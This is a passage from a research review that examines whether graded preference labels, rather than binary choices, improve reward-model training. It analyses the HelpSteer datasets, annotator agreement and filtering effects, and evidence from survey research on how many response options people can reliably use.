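They also report that a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary labels. Only the first model was trained to minimise that error. The binary model's predictions may also be on a different scale, even though the two kinds of label were matched for overall spread during training. A correlation between predicted and stated amounts would be a fairer test because it doesn't depend on scale.

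#### Choosing between two models

In the simplest and most informative experiment, annotators compared the answers of two models that differed on only three prompts, giving both a choice and an amount for each prompt. They then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers trained a single parameter θ, the share of the time that a mixture of the two models answers as model 1.

If each model has one fixed answer per prompt, the reward gap in favour of model 1's answer is the same for all three prompts:

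$$g = \beta \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

Here β is a constant that sets the unit. Binary DPO sets σ(g) to the share of prompts that model 1 wins, so it favours the model with more wins. Squared error sets g to the average amount, counting amounts for model 2's answers as negative, so it favours the model with the larger total. With binary labels, squared error would also favour the model with more wins. Any difference in which model is favoured therefore comes from the labels, not the loss.

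Adding up the amounts picked the annotator's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and counting wins did so in 83.3%. The two rules disagreed in 48 cases, where the amounts were right 44 times and the wins 16 times. (Either choice counted as right if the annotator had no overall preference.)

This is good evidence that the amounts contain information missing from the choices. But the same people supplied the amounts and the overall verdicts, so some may have reached a verdict by adding up their own numbers. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, and selecting it that way may exaggerate the difference.

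#### Training a chat model on the amounts

Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on CardinalPrefs with either binary DPO or a squared-error version whose targets were the stated amounts. The next table shows how often each model's implied reward was higher for the preferred response in held-out pairs. The weighted columns count each pair in proportion to its stated amount. The parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

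| β | Binary | Amounts | Binary, weighted | Amounts, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 (main result) | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

In the main result, both models are close to chance on the unweighted measure. When important pairs count for more, the model trained on amounts does about four points better than the other, as Whitfill and Slocum predicted. Changing β moved that model's accuracy from 65% to 34%, a much larger effect than most of the differences between the methods. Accuracy so far below chance suggests a problem with the training or the test. Whitfill and Slocum describe the results as robust to β because the model trained on amounts is never worse than the other.

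Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then sorted the held-out pairs by whether the difference was in substance or style. Training on amounts did better on substance (47.2% to 44.8%) and worse on style (55.6% to 66.7%). The style figures match five-ninths and six-ninths, so the style group may have been as small as nine pairs.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, the model trained on amounts beat GPT-4's answers 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on binary labels. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins. That is about 30 wins against 19, a difference of less than two standard errors if each prompt is counted once. The two models scored almost the same on knowledge tests such as MMLU.

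The full training run also changes both the loss and the labels, and only squared error gives every pair a finite target. Training with squared error and the same target size for every pair would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the labels. An existing method, IPO, does essentially this with binary labels, but the experiments don't include it.

### Which comparisons isolate the labels

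| Comparison | Labels | Loss | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with and without margins | Strength added | Margin added | None |
| HelpSteer2, ratings against preferences | Different | Different | Annotators rate single responses |
| Slider against choice, in robotics | Different | Different | Different interface |
| Learned thresholds against fixed constants | Same | Different | None intended |
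| Learned thresholds against plain Bradley–Terry | Strength added | Different | Ties can be used |
| Khorasani and colleagues, margins against binary DPO | Strength added | Margin added | None |
| Whitfill and Slocum, choice between two models | Amounts added | Different, but doesn't affect the choice | None |
| Whitfill and Slocum, full training | Amounts added | Different | None |

Only the choice between two models isolates the effect of the labels, and it compares binary choices with open-ended amounts, not scales with different numbers of levels. The margin comparisons come close to isolating it, but they combine the effect of having any margin with the effect of matching the margin to preference strength. A control run that gave every pair the average margin would separate the two effects.

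None of these experiments varies only the number of categories in the human labels. This would be straightforward with the ordered logit, which works with any number of categories. A researcher could merge the seven HelpSteer labels into five and then three, and train on the same pairs each time. To include a binary version, they would have to leave out ties at every level so that the pairs stay the same. The comparison would measure how much information is lost by merging labels, although people offered only three options might answer differently from what their merged labels suggest.

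Such an experiment would need many more runs than the published experiments used. If benchmark scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, it would take about 32 runs at each level for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors.

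## Whether annotators report strength consistently

Training on graded labels assumes that a +2 records a stronger preference than a +1, even when different annotators give them. Checking two predictions of the threshold model would test this. Annotators should rarely disagree about which response is better when the responses differ greatly, and most labels should be weak on pairs where annotators do disagree. With judgement noise of 1, annotators pick the worse response 31% of the time at a preference strength of 0.5 but only 2% of the time at a strength of 2.

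Both predictions are about differences between pairs. In the model, judgements of the same pair are independent, so the next annotator is as likely to reverse a +3 as a +1 on that pair. Strong labels predict agreement only because they are more common on pairs with large true differences.

### Agreement before and after filtering

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2 with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

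$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between two labels on the same pair}}{\text{mean squared difference between two labels on unrelated pairs}}$$

The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489, which the researchers call moderate. If annotators use the levels in similar proportions, kappa is roughly the correlation between two people's labels, so about half of the variation comes from differences between pairs and half from people labelling the same pair differently. In the threshold model with Gaussian strengths, two annotators would disagree about direction on about a third of pairs.

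Kappa measures agreement on direction and level together, but NVIDIA's filtering figures allow a separate estimate for direction. Labels that favour the same response run from 1 to 3 in strength, so three labels can span more than two points only if they favour different responses. The labels were therefore split on direction in all of the 10% of tasks that NVIDIA dropped for a large spread. They were also split in the 22% of remaining pairs with a final label of zero. Overall, even the three most similar labels were split on direction in around 30% of tasks.

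Annotators should agree on the exact level much less often than on direction. On a six-level scale with thresholds at 0, ±1.5 and ±2.5, two labels for the running pair would agree on direction 80% of the time but on the exact level only 36%. Low exact agreement is therefore compatible with annotators dividing a continuous judgement into levels.

After filtering, HelpSteer2's kappa rose to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. These figures are weak evidence of how reliable the annotators were. If three annotators picked among the six levels at random, NVIDIA's spread rule would drop 72% of pairs, and the remaining labels would still have a kappa of about 0.8. NVIDIA dropped only 10%, so its annotators weren't guessing, but the raw kappa and the share of dropped pairs are better evidence of reliability than the filtered kappa.

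Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, also after filtering. They compare it with HelpSteer2's 0.878, but HelpSteer3's figure includes the zeros, so HelpSteer2's 0.843 is the closer match. Kappa also depends on how much the pairs vary. It was 0.896 for HelpSteer3's general subset and 0.857 for its multilingual subset, where the labels varied less. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a typical difference between two annotators of about 0.9 levels in both subsets.

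### Strength as a predictor of agreement

In their HelpSteer3 audit, Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator's label at a time and compared it with the direction the others agreed on. They fixed three strength bands in advance.

| Average strength of the remaining labels | Held-out labels | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
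| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the top and bottom bands was 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.98 to 4.32. A larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 held-out labels, gave a difference of 4.20 points.

These results match the threshold model's first prediction, but NVIDIA's filter would have produced the same pattern whatever the annotators did. A label qualifies for the test only if the other two labels for that pair agree, so a pair that splits two against one contributes one held-out label, the dissenting one, and a unanimous pair contributes three. The bottom band contains 118 reversals. If these came from 118 split pairs and the other 2,349 pairs were unanimous, there would be 7,165 held-out labels from 2,467 pairs, the totals that Khorasani and colleagues report.

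The audit therefore used three labels per pair, evidently the three that NVIDIA kept. Under the spread rule, only the weakest labels can disagree about direction, so every reversal fell in the bottom band.

Khorasani and colleagues warn that their figures apply only where the remaining annotators agree. They also say the audit does not show that the strength levels are equally spaced or that they are calibrated, with each level corresponding to a known probability of agreement. Even without this restriction, agreement rates that rise with strength would fit many different spacings.

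The filter also affects training. Suppose three annotators label the running pair on the six-level scale. The filter would drop the pair 20% of the time and give it a zero 10% of the time. Among the remaining labels, 99.8% would favour the better response, compared with 88.5% of individual labels. A Bradley–Terry model trained on many of these filtered labels would learn a reward gap of about 6.1 instead of 2.04, because the filter removes most of the flips that the model needs to infer the strength of the preference.

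HelpSteer2 provides another check, because its annotators also rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. The final preference label had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two ratings. The ratings differed by one point in 58.0% of the slight preferences, and by three or four points in 93.4% of the strong preferences. This is good evidence that the levels are in the right order, but weaker evidence that annotators are consistent over time, because they rated the responses just before comparing them and may have wanted their answers to match.

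### Differences in how people use the scale

Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer3's multilingual labels are weaker than the rest because the two companies train annotators differently or because the prompts were easier. HelpSteer2 complicates both explanations. (ShareGPT and WildChat are public collections of chatbot conversations.)

| Labels | Company | Source of prompts | Where labels cluster |
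|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | Near ±2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near ±2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

The company alone can't explain the pattern, because Scale AI also supplied the HelpSteer2 labels. The source of prompts can't explain it either, because the coding prompts came from ShareGPT. Scale AI may have changed its annotator training between the projects, or coding answers may differ more clearly in quality. To separate how annotators use the scale from real differences between pairs, NVIDIA could have both companies label the same pairs and keep all the raw labels. Annotators who only spread their labels more widely would disagree about which response is better no more often than the others.

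*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest measurements for individual annotators, taken from expert judgements of Chinese paintings. Five experts in each of three categories of painting rated 50 works from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and coloration. After a two-day break, the same experts compared works in pairs and could declare a tie. The study produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

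The share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another, and average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, because each panel judged a different category. But every category contained good, medium and poor works, so differences in how the experts used the scale are the more likely cause of most of it. These differences remained even though the experts had calibrated by studying reference paintings for each score before starting and could look at them again at any time.

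Pairwise comparison reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but those experts might instead have found the paintings harder to tell apart. Having experts repeat the same comparisons could separate the two explanations. An expert with a wide tie band would often switch between a tie and a preference but rarely from one painting to the other, while an expert with more judgement noise would also switch from one painting to the other.

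The study repeated 30 pairs for each expert. Experts gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time, depending on the expert. The published rates of unanimous and near-unanimous answers imply that two different experts agreed on 63% to 70% of pairs. If the repeated pairs were typical, even the least consistent expert agreed with their own earlier answers more often than experts agreed with one another. That points to lasting differences between experts in taste or in tie bands, as well as judgement noise.

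Measured self-agreement may be slightly too high, because as few as ten other pairs separated the repeats and experts may have remembered their answers. The range between experts is weak evidence that they differ in consistency, because with 30 repeats each, chance alone would make an 85% agreement rate vary by about six points, if each pair counts once.

### Errors on clear cases

In the threshold model, errors disappear as cases become clearer. Peri, Curry and colleagues tested a similar prediction in *PreferenceNet* (2021), a paper on designing fair auctions. They told 140 people that an advertising auction was fair if it showed each advert to two groups at equal rates, then asked each person to judge 30 scenarios as fair or unfair. The scenarios came from a bank of 64, each with a score for unequal treatment.

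Disagreement was highest near a score of 0.7, where participants' answers switched between fair and unfair. It fell on both sides, as the model predicts, but never reached zero. Peri and colleagues therefore added a minimum error rate of 15%. The formula they print would give a 15% error rate everywhere, because it takes the smaller of two numbers and the other is always above 0.5. They presumably meant

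$$P(\text{error}) = \max\left[1 - k\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{|x-\mu|}{\sigma}\right),\ f\right]$$

where x is the scenario's score, μ is the boundary, σ is the spread of the responses, k = 1.05 and f = 0.15. Errors then fall from 47.5% at the boundary to 15% far from it.

The simplest explanation for the 15% floor is that participants sometimes lapsed in attention. Answering 30% of questions at random would produce it, and the survey paid $1.92 however long people took. Peri and colleagues instead attribute the floor to inherent noise in how people understand fairness. Some participants may also have misread the definition or used their own. Asking each person about the clearest scenarios twice would have helped separate random answers from misreadings, because random answers would often have changed while a misreading would have produced the same wrong answer both times.

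Crowdworkers made these yes-or-no judgements against a stated definition, so the 15% may not apply to comparisons of AI responses. If it did, it would seriously distort the reward gaps that a model learns from binary labels. With 30% random answers, the running pair would have a gap of 1.21 and a pair with a strength of 4 would have a gap of 1.73. The second preference is more than three times as strong, but its gap would be only 1.4 times as large.

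### Preferences constructed on the spot

The threshold model assumes that a person's label reflects a stable preference plus noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no such stable preference. They draw on decades of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or built a judgement from whatever came to mind. People may also choose A over B but give B the higher rating, which is hard to explain if the choice and the rating come from one latent value.

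The researchers accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable preferences, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Their objection concerns people with no preference at all, and answers that change with features a model shouldn't learn, such as wording or order.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets of scores on 100-point scales, not pairwise labels. In PRISM, people score AI responses, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful prompts are. The researchers looked for cases where one person had scored two very similar items, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

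The PluriHarms figure overstates inconsistency, because four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning and one prompt in each of those pairs should have scored higher. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Such differences could come from the wording, a lapse or judgement noise. Having annotators score the original prompt again, as well as the reworded one, would show how much the wording adds to the differences.

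In PRISM, some annotators scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Category | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 57% |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement problem, such as careless reading | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

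These percentages are shares of the inconsistent repeats only, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings lack an underlying preference. The categories also depend partly on the content, because the researchers put every inconsistency on generic content in the first category, reasoning that such content gives no basis for a preference.

In one of these cases, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They may have had no view of the greeting, or they may have found it adequate each time but had no fixed idea of what score an adequate greeting deserves, in which case only the thresholds moved. A pairwise comparison would avoid much of this. Someone with no preference between two greetings would choose each about half the time, and the Bradley–Terry model would correctly learn a gap of zero.

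#### Whether the inconsistency is biased

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms isn't symmetric noise. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

But the upper limit of the scale could produce this association even if the noise is symmetric. Suppose two annotators both have judgement noise of 20 points, but one's latent judgements are centred on 70 and the other's on 110. Because scores stop at 100, the first annotator's repeated scores would differ by at least 15 points about 58% of the time, and the second's about 17%. The stricter annotator would look more consistent only because most of their scores would be 100. Removing the less consistent annotators would then select for strict use of the scale rather than reliable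 judgement. Comparing annotators on prompts that they all score near the middle would test this explanation.

The researchers reject inattention as the main cause because the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the results, although someone can pass a few checks and still answer some questions carelessly. The researchers say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

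### What repeated labels would separate

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking annotators by giving them some pairs twice. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. A careful annotator still gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2. The chance that the two labels agree is then

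$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Alternatively, an expert can check some of the labels. This is difficult because a careful annotator may disagree with the expert. For three preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that even the best possible test would need about 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. Repeated pairs avoid this problem because a stable difference in taste doesn't make an annotator's answers less consistent.

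A single agreement rate still can't separate carelessness from judgement noise. If 85% of repeats agree, η(1 − δ) is 0.7, so the annotator might be careful 70% of the time and perfectly stable (η = 0.7, δ = 0), or always careful but less stable (η = 1, δ = 0.3). The model also uses the same δ for every pair, whereas in the threshold model careful annotators change their minds mainly about close pairs.

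We can use that difference to separate the causes. The table gives the expected agreement between two binary labels for the running pair and for a much clearer pair with a strength of 4. The third row assumes that each person has a fixed preference, and that 88.5% of people prefer the better response in the running pair and everyone prefers it in the clear pair. The last row adds a bias towards the first or second position that varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.75.

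| Cause of disagreement | Running pair, same person twice | Running pair, two people | Clear pair, same person twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement noise of 1 | 80% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| The same noise, with 30% random answers | 65% | 65% | 74% |
| Stable differences in taste | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| The same noise, with different leans by position | 77% | 72% | Almost 100% |

Researchers can detect lapses by using clear pairs, and stable differences between annotators by comparing self-agreement with agreement between people. They can detect position bias by showing the same pair in the opposite order. In the last row, swapping the order would reduce self-agreement on the running pair from 77% to 68%.

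The repeated comparisons also need graded labels, because binary ones can't show how large a difference an annotator requires before choosing a stronger label. An annotator who gives stronger labels to the same perceived differences would switch which response they prefer as often as others do, while one who sees larger differences, with the same noise, would switch less often.

Repeating twenty clear pairs would be enough to catch an annotator who answers 30% of questions at random, since all twenty repeat answers would match the first ones only about 0.3% of the time. With 5% random answers, all twenty would match 37% of the time. To measure a 5% rate, researchers would need to pool repeats across annotators before any filter removes the labels that disagree.

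## How many response options people can use

Psychologists and market researchers have long tested scales by asking the same questions with different numbers of response options. In most of these experiments, people rate a single thing, such as a restaurant or a statement about themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels. The researchers judge a scale by its reliability (how closely repeated or related answers agree) and its validity (how well the answers match another measure of the same thing).

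### From two options to a hundred

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person used every scale from 2 to 11 options, in random order, and also rated each aspect by writing a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

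The next table gives results for some of the scales. Alpha (Cronbach's alpha) measures how closely the answers to the five questions agree. The validity column gives the correlation with an overall rating of the shop or restaurant. The last two columns give respondents' ratings of the scales themselves, out of 100.

| Options | Retest correlation | Alpha | Validity | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
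|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

Respondents disliked the two-option scale far more than its reliability would justify. The differences in alpha and validity between the scales were not statistically significant. But everyone rated the same service on all eleven scales in one questionnaire, so people could have carried an answer over from one scale to the next, which would make the scales look more alike than they are.

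*Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), a study led by Leonard Simms, randomly assigned 1,358 students to groups that used different response scales. Some groups had between 2 and 11 options, and one had a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark a position. According to the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), everyone completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, and each group tried both an even and an odd number of options, except the group with the line, which used it twice. Scales with two to five options were less precise, and neither the line nor having more than six options gave any further advantage. Correlations with outside measures did not follow the same pattern.

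### Why the gain levels off

Reliability would level off even if there were no limit to how many levels people could tell apart. A popular explanation for the plateau, however, is that people can't tell more than about seven levels apart. Simms says that the top steps of a nine-point scale go "beyond our cognitive capacity".

Suppose an annotator labels every pair in a set twice, using fixed, well-spaced thresholds, and the true strengths of the pairs vary as much as the judgement noise. The correlation between the two sets of labels then depends on the number of levels as follows.

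| Levels | Correlation between repeated labels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.49 |
| Continuous | 0.50 |

Rounding accounts for the whole difference between the rows. At seven levels almost no rounding error remains, and the rest of the inconsistency is judgement noise, which no scale can reduce. A plateau at six or seven options is therefore poor evidence of a mental limit.

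A fall in reliability on long scales would be better evidence, because the model predicts that reliability keeps rising slightly. Preston and Colman found a fall, from 0.94 with nine options to 0.90 with 101, but this is one of 55 possible comparisons between their scales, and its p-value is about 0.035. The 101-point scale also had a different format, since people wrote a number instead of circling one.

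Extra levels stop helping sooner if annotators' thresholds move. Suppose +2 starts at 1.5 in an annotator's first session and at 1.0 in the second. The share of labels at +2 or above for the pair in the running example rises from 38% to 58%, although the annotator's view of the responses hasn't changed. Dividing a level in two helps only if the new threshold varies little from one use to the next compared with the width of the levels. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises a 1980 review by E. P. Cox that makes a similar argument. Cox thought that two or three options were too few, that more than nine were not worthwhile, and that no single number suits every purpose.

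Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, gave 7,042 online workers eight statements about well-being, with 4, 6 or 11 response options, then let them answer again on a scale of their choice. On the chosen scales, 55–58% of people used the categories in the ordinary way, meaning that every category was the most likely answer somewhere along the latent scale. That was 12–15% more than on the assigned scales. The others favoured some categories and neglected others, so a particular person may effectively use far fewer than eleven categories on an eleven-point scale.

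### Higher reliability without better validity

Two later projects repeated the comparison with other questionnaires. Donnellan and Rakhshani (2023), in *How Does the Number of Response Options Impact the Psychometric Properties*, ran three experiments on a self-esteem scale, with 739, 2,358 and 1,461 people. Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?*, tested a personality questionnaire on samples of 893 and 1,213. In both projects, alpha was lower with few options, but the difference largely disappeared with ordinal alpha, which estimates how closely the latent judgements behind the answers agree.

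The threshold model predicts this if people form the same judgement whatever the scale and only the rounding changes. In the table above, a correlation of 0.33 between binary labels corresponds to a correlation of 0.50 between the underlying judgements. Ordinal alpha doesn't make the binary answers more precise, though, so rounding error still affects a researcher who has to use individual answers.

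Neither project found that more options consistently improved correlations with outside measures, but the expected improvement is tiny. If alpha rises from 0.81 to 0.85, as it did between two and seven options in Preston and Colman's study, a correlation of 0.30 with an outside measure should rise to about 0.31. Even with 1,000 people on each scale, the sampling error in each correlation would be about 0.03.

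Hubatka, Cígler and Elek (2026), in *Spurious Reliability Increase?*, used people's height as the outside measure, which is much easier to predict. They had 846 people answer items such as "A lot of trousers are too short for me" with two, six and ten options. Reliability was lower with two options, but validity was the same. They suggest that the extra reliability with more options may be spurious, because answers can be consistent across questions for reasons unrelated to height, such as a habit of choosing extreme options.

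*Researching response-scale format effects in questionnaires* (Cígler, Ježek and Rečka, 2024), from the same project, gives some support for this. Even after the analysis accounted for what the questionnaire measures, answers on the six- and ten-option versions had more in common with each other than either had with the two-option answers. The question is not settled, because Hubatka and colleagues describe the differences on the height questionnaire as small, and there may have been little extra validity to find.

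The practical alternative to offering more options is to ask more questions. *How do questionnaires measure?* (2026), from INPSY, where the height researchers work, recommends this because people answer yes-or-no questions faster. By a standard formula, about seven of Preston and Colman's two-option questions would have the same alpha as five of their seven-option questions.

### Sliders and 0–100 scales

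People who can give any number from 0 to 100 tend to use round ones. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, for example, one person's three scores for a greeting were 10, 50 and 100. If everyone answers in multiples of 10, the scale has 11 levels in practice, and if they answer in multiples of 25, it has five.

This clustering matters less than it seems to, because it removes very little detail that another judgement would have reproduced. On a slider covering preference strengths from −3 to +3, judgement noise of 1 would equal about 17 points, and two judgements of the running pair would differ by nearly 20 points on average. Rounding to the nearest ten would increase the typical error by less than 2%, and rounding to the nearest 25 by about 9%.

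For the same reason, a slider should not give many more usable levels than a seven-point scale, and experiments support this. In Simms's study, a line had no advantage over a scale with six options. Preston and Colman's 101-point scale was no more reliable than their seven-point one, and their respondents rated it the hardest and slowest to use.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared numerical ranges on material closer to preference data. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items, including AI outputs, from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The reliability of the panel's average score was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. Averaging twelve people's scores hides most of their disagreement, and the equivalent reliability for one person is about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. The widest range was no more reliable than the narrowest. But students could use fractions on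 every scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers rather than the number of response options.

If a slider's marker starts at the centre, the recorded answer is the same whether an annotator sees no difference or never touched the slider, unless the software requires a click. Neither sliders nor fixed scales can record answers beyond their ends, and this limits short scales most. Rakhshani and colleagues found that more people reached the highest or lowest possible total score when questions had only two or three options.

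In *PRE* (2024), annotators compared texts by placing their preference on a scale from −3 to 3, but they could enter any real number. The whole numbers give people familiar reference points, and they can enter values in between to make finer distinctions. The share of answers that aren't whole numbers would show how often annotators want to do so.

### The effect of a middle option

Simms opposes a middle option because people choose it when they are unsure, uninterested or in a hurry. Kutscher and Eid left it off their shorter scales for a similar reason, and also cited evidence that scales with an even number of options are about as reliable and valid as those with an odd number.

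This objection is weaker for comparisons. The middle of an attitude scale can mean indifference, ignorance or mixed feelings, but "about the same" is a definite answer when the question is which of two responses is better. *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* tested comparisons by asking people which of two statements describes them better, with two, four or five options. The two samples included more than 4,000 people in total, according to the University of Illinois' *New research points to better way to assess noncognitive abilities* (2023). The graded versions were more reliable than the binary choice, and people found them easier. The researchers recommend including a middle option.

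How often people use a tie option depends heavily on the instructions. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators compared tutoring dialogues and could answer "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first five annotators listed made 600 judgements and chose that answer five times. With the running example's tie band of ±0.5, people would call 38% of equally good pairs ties, so instructions like these probably shrink the band to almost zero.

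Simms worries that annotators will choose the middle option to avoid deciding. A developer can check for this by including some pairs in which one item is clearly better. At a true strength of 4, judgement noise produces a tie only about once in 4,000 judgements, so an annotator who calls several such pairs equal is probably avoiding the decision.

### What carries over to AI responses

Reliability means something different for preference labels than for personality tests. A personality test is meant to rank people, so a person's habit of choosing high answers can raise its reliability. The same habit is a source of error for a reward model, which has to rank responses. Of the two explanations for better reliability, only less rounding is useful to a reward model, not more consistent use of the scale.

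Studies of graded comparisons are the closest match to preference labelling, and their results support offering more than two options. *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High* found that more categories increased reliability when people compared statements about themselves. In *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons*, De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov (2013) had 122 students compare brands or products on scales with five, seven, nine or eleven points. The study is useful for deciding how many points a graded scale should have, but it did not test the binary choice most reward models are trained on.

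How much developers would gain depends on how consistently people judge AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI responses on a five-point scale and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and "slightly better" labels were less consistent than "much better" ones. The model predicts 67% agreement for binary choices if true preference strengths vary as much as the noise. The judgements may be a little steadier than that, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change. The sampling error is at least five percentage points.

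At this level of noise, the correlations in the earlier table apply, and one seven-level label is worth about 1.8 binary labels on the same pair. Annotators have to read two long responses before choosing, so extra options add relatively little time, whereas a second binary label needs a second reading. INPSY's advice to ask more questions instead of adding options therefore doesn't suit this task well.

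### A direct test

Researchers could find out how many options annotators can use by having the same people judge pairs with two, three, five and seven options and with a slider. The pairs should range from near-ties to obvious errors. Each annotator would use the scales in random order, in separate sessions and on different pairs, which avoids the carry-over in Preston and Colman's design. The researchers would rotate the pairs across annotators so that every pair is judged on every scale. According to *Patient Satisfaction Measurement*, the main advantage of testing everyone on every format is better control over differences between people. That study used separate groups because hospital patients might be tired, but paid annotators can spread the work over several weeks.

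Annotators would then judge each pair again on the same scale at least a week later, with the two responses in reverse order half the time. Order can matter even when people compare short descriptions. In *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states*, people who saw a pair of health conditions twice made the same choice 78% of the time when the order stayed the same and 73% when it was reversed. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* reports a smaller difference, 74.1% compared with 72.7%.

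The correlation between repeated binary labels can be used to predict the correlation for every other scale. If it is 0.33, repeated seven-level labels should correlate at about 0.48, provided the thresholds are well spaced and don't change between repeats. A lower correlation would suggest that annotators can't place the extra thresholds consistently, and a higher one would suggest that they remember their earlier answers. Researchers should also merge the seven-level labels into three and compare them with labels from people who had only three options. If the two sets differ, the number of options has changed how people answer as well as how much their answers are rounded.

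The test also needs a measure of validity that shared habits can't inflate. A separate panel of perhaps 30 people per pair could make binary choices, and the researchers could check which scale's labels best predict the panel's vote when each scale gets the same annotation time.

If the table's correlations are right, comparing two levels with seven would take about 270 repeated judgements on each scale for the difference to equal two standard errors. Comparing five levels with seven would take around 18,000 on each, if the two sets were independent.
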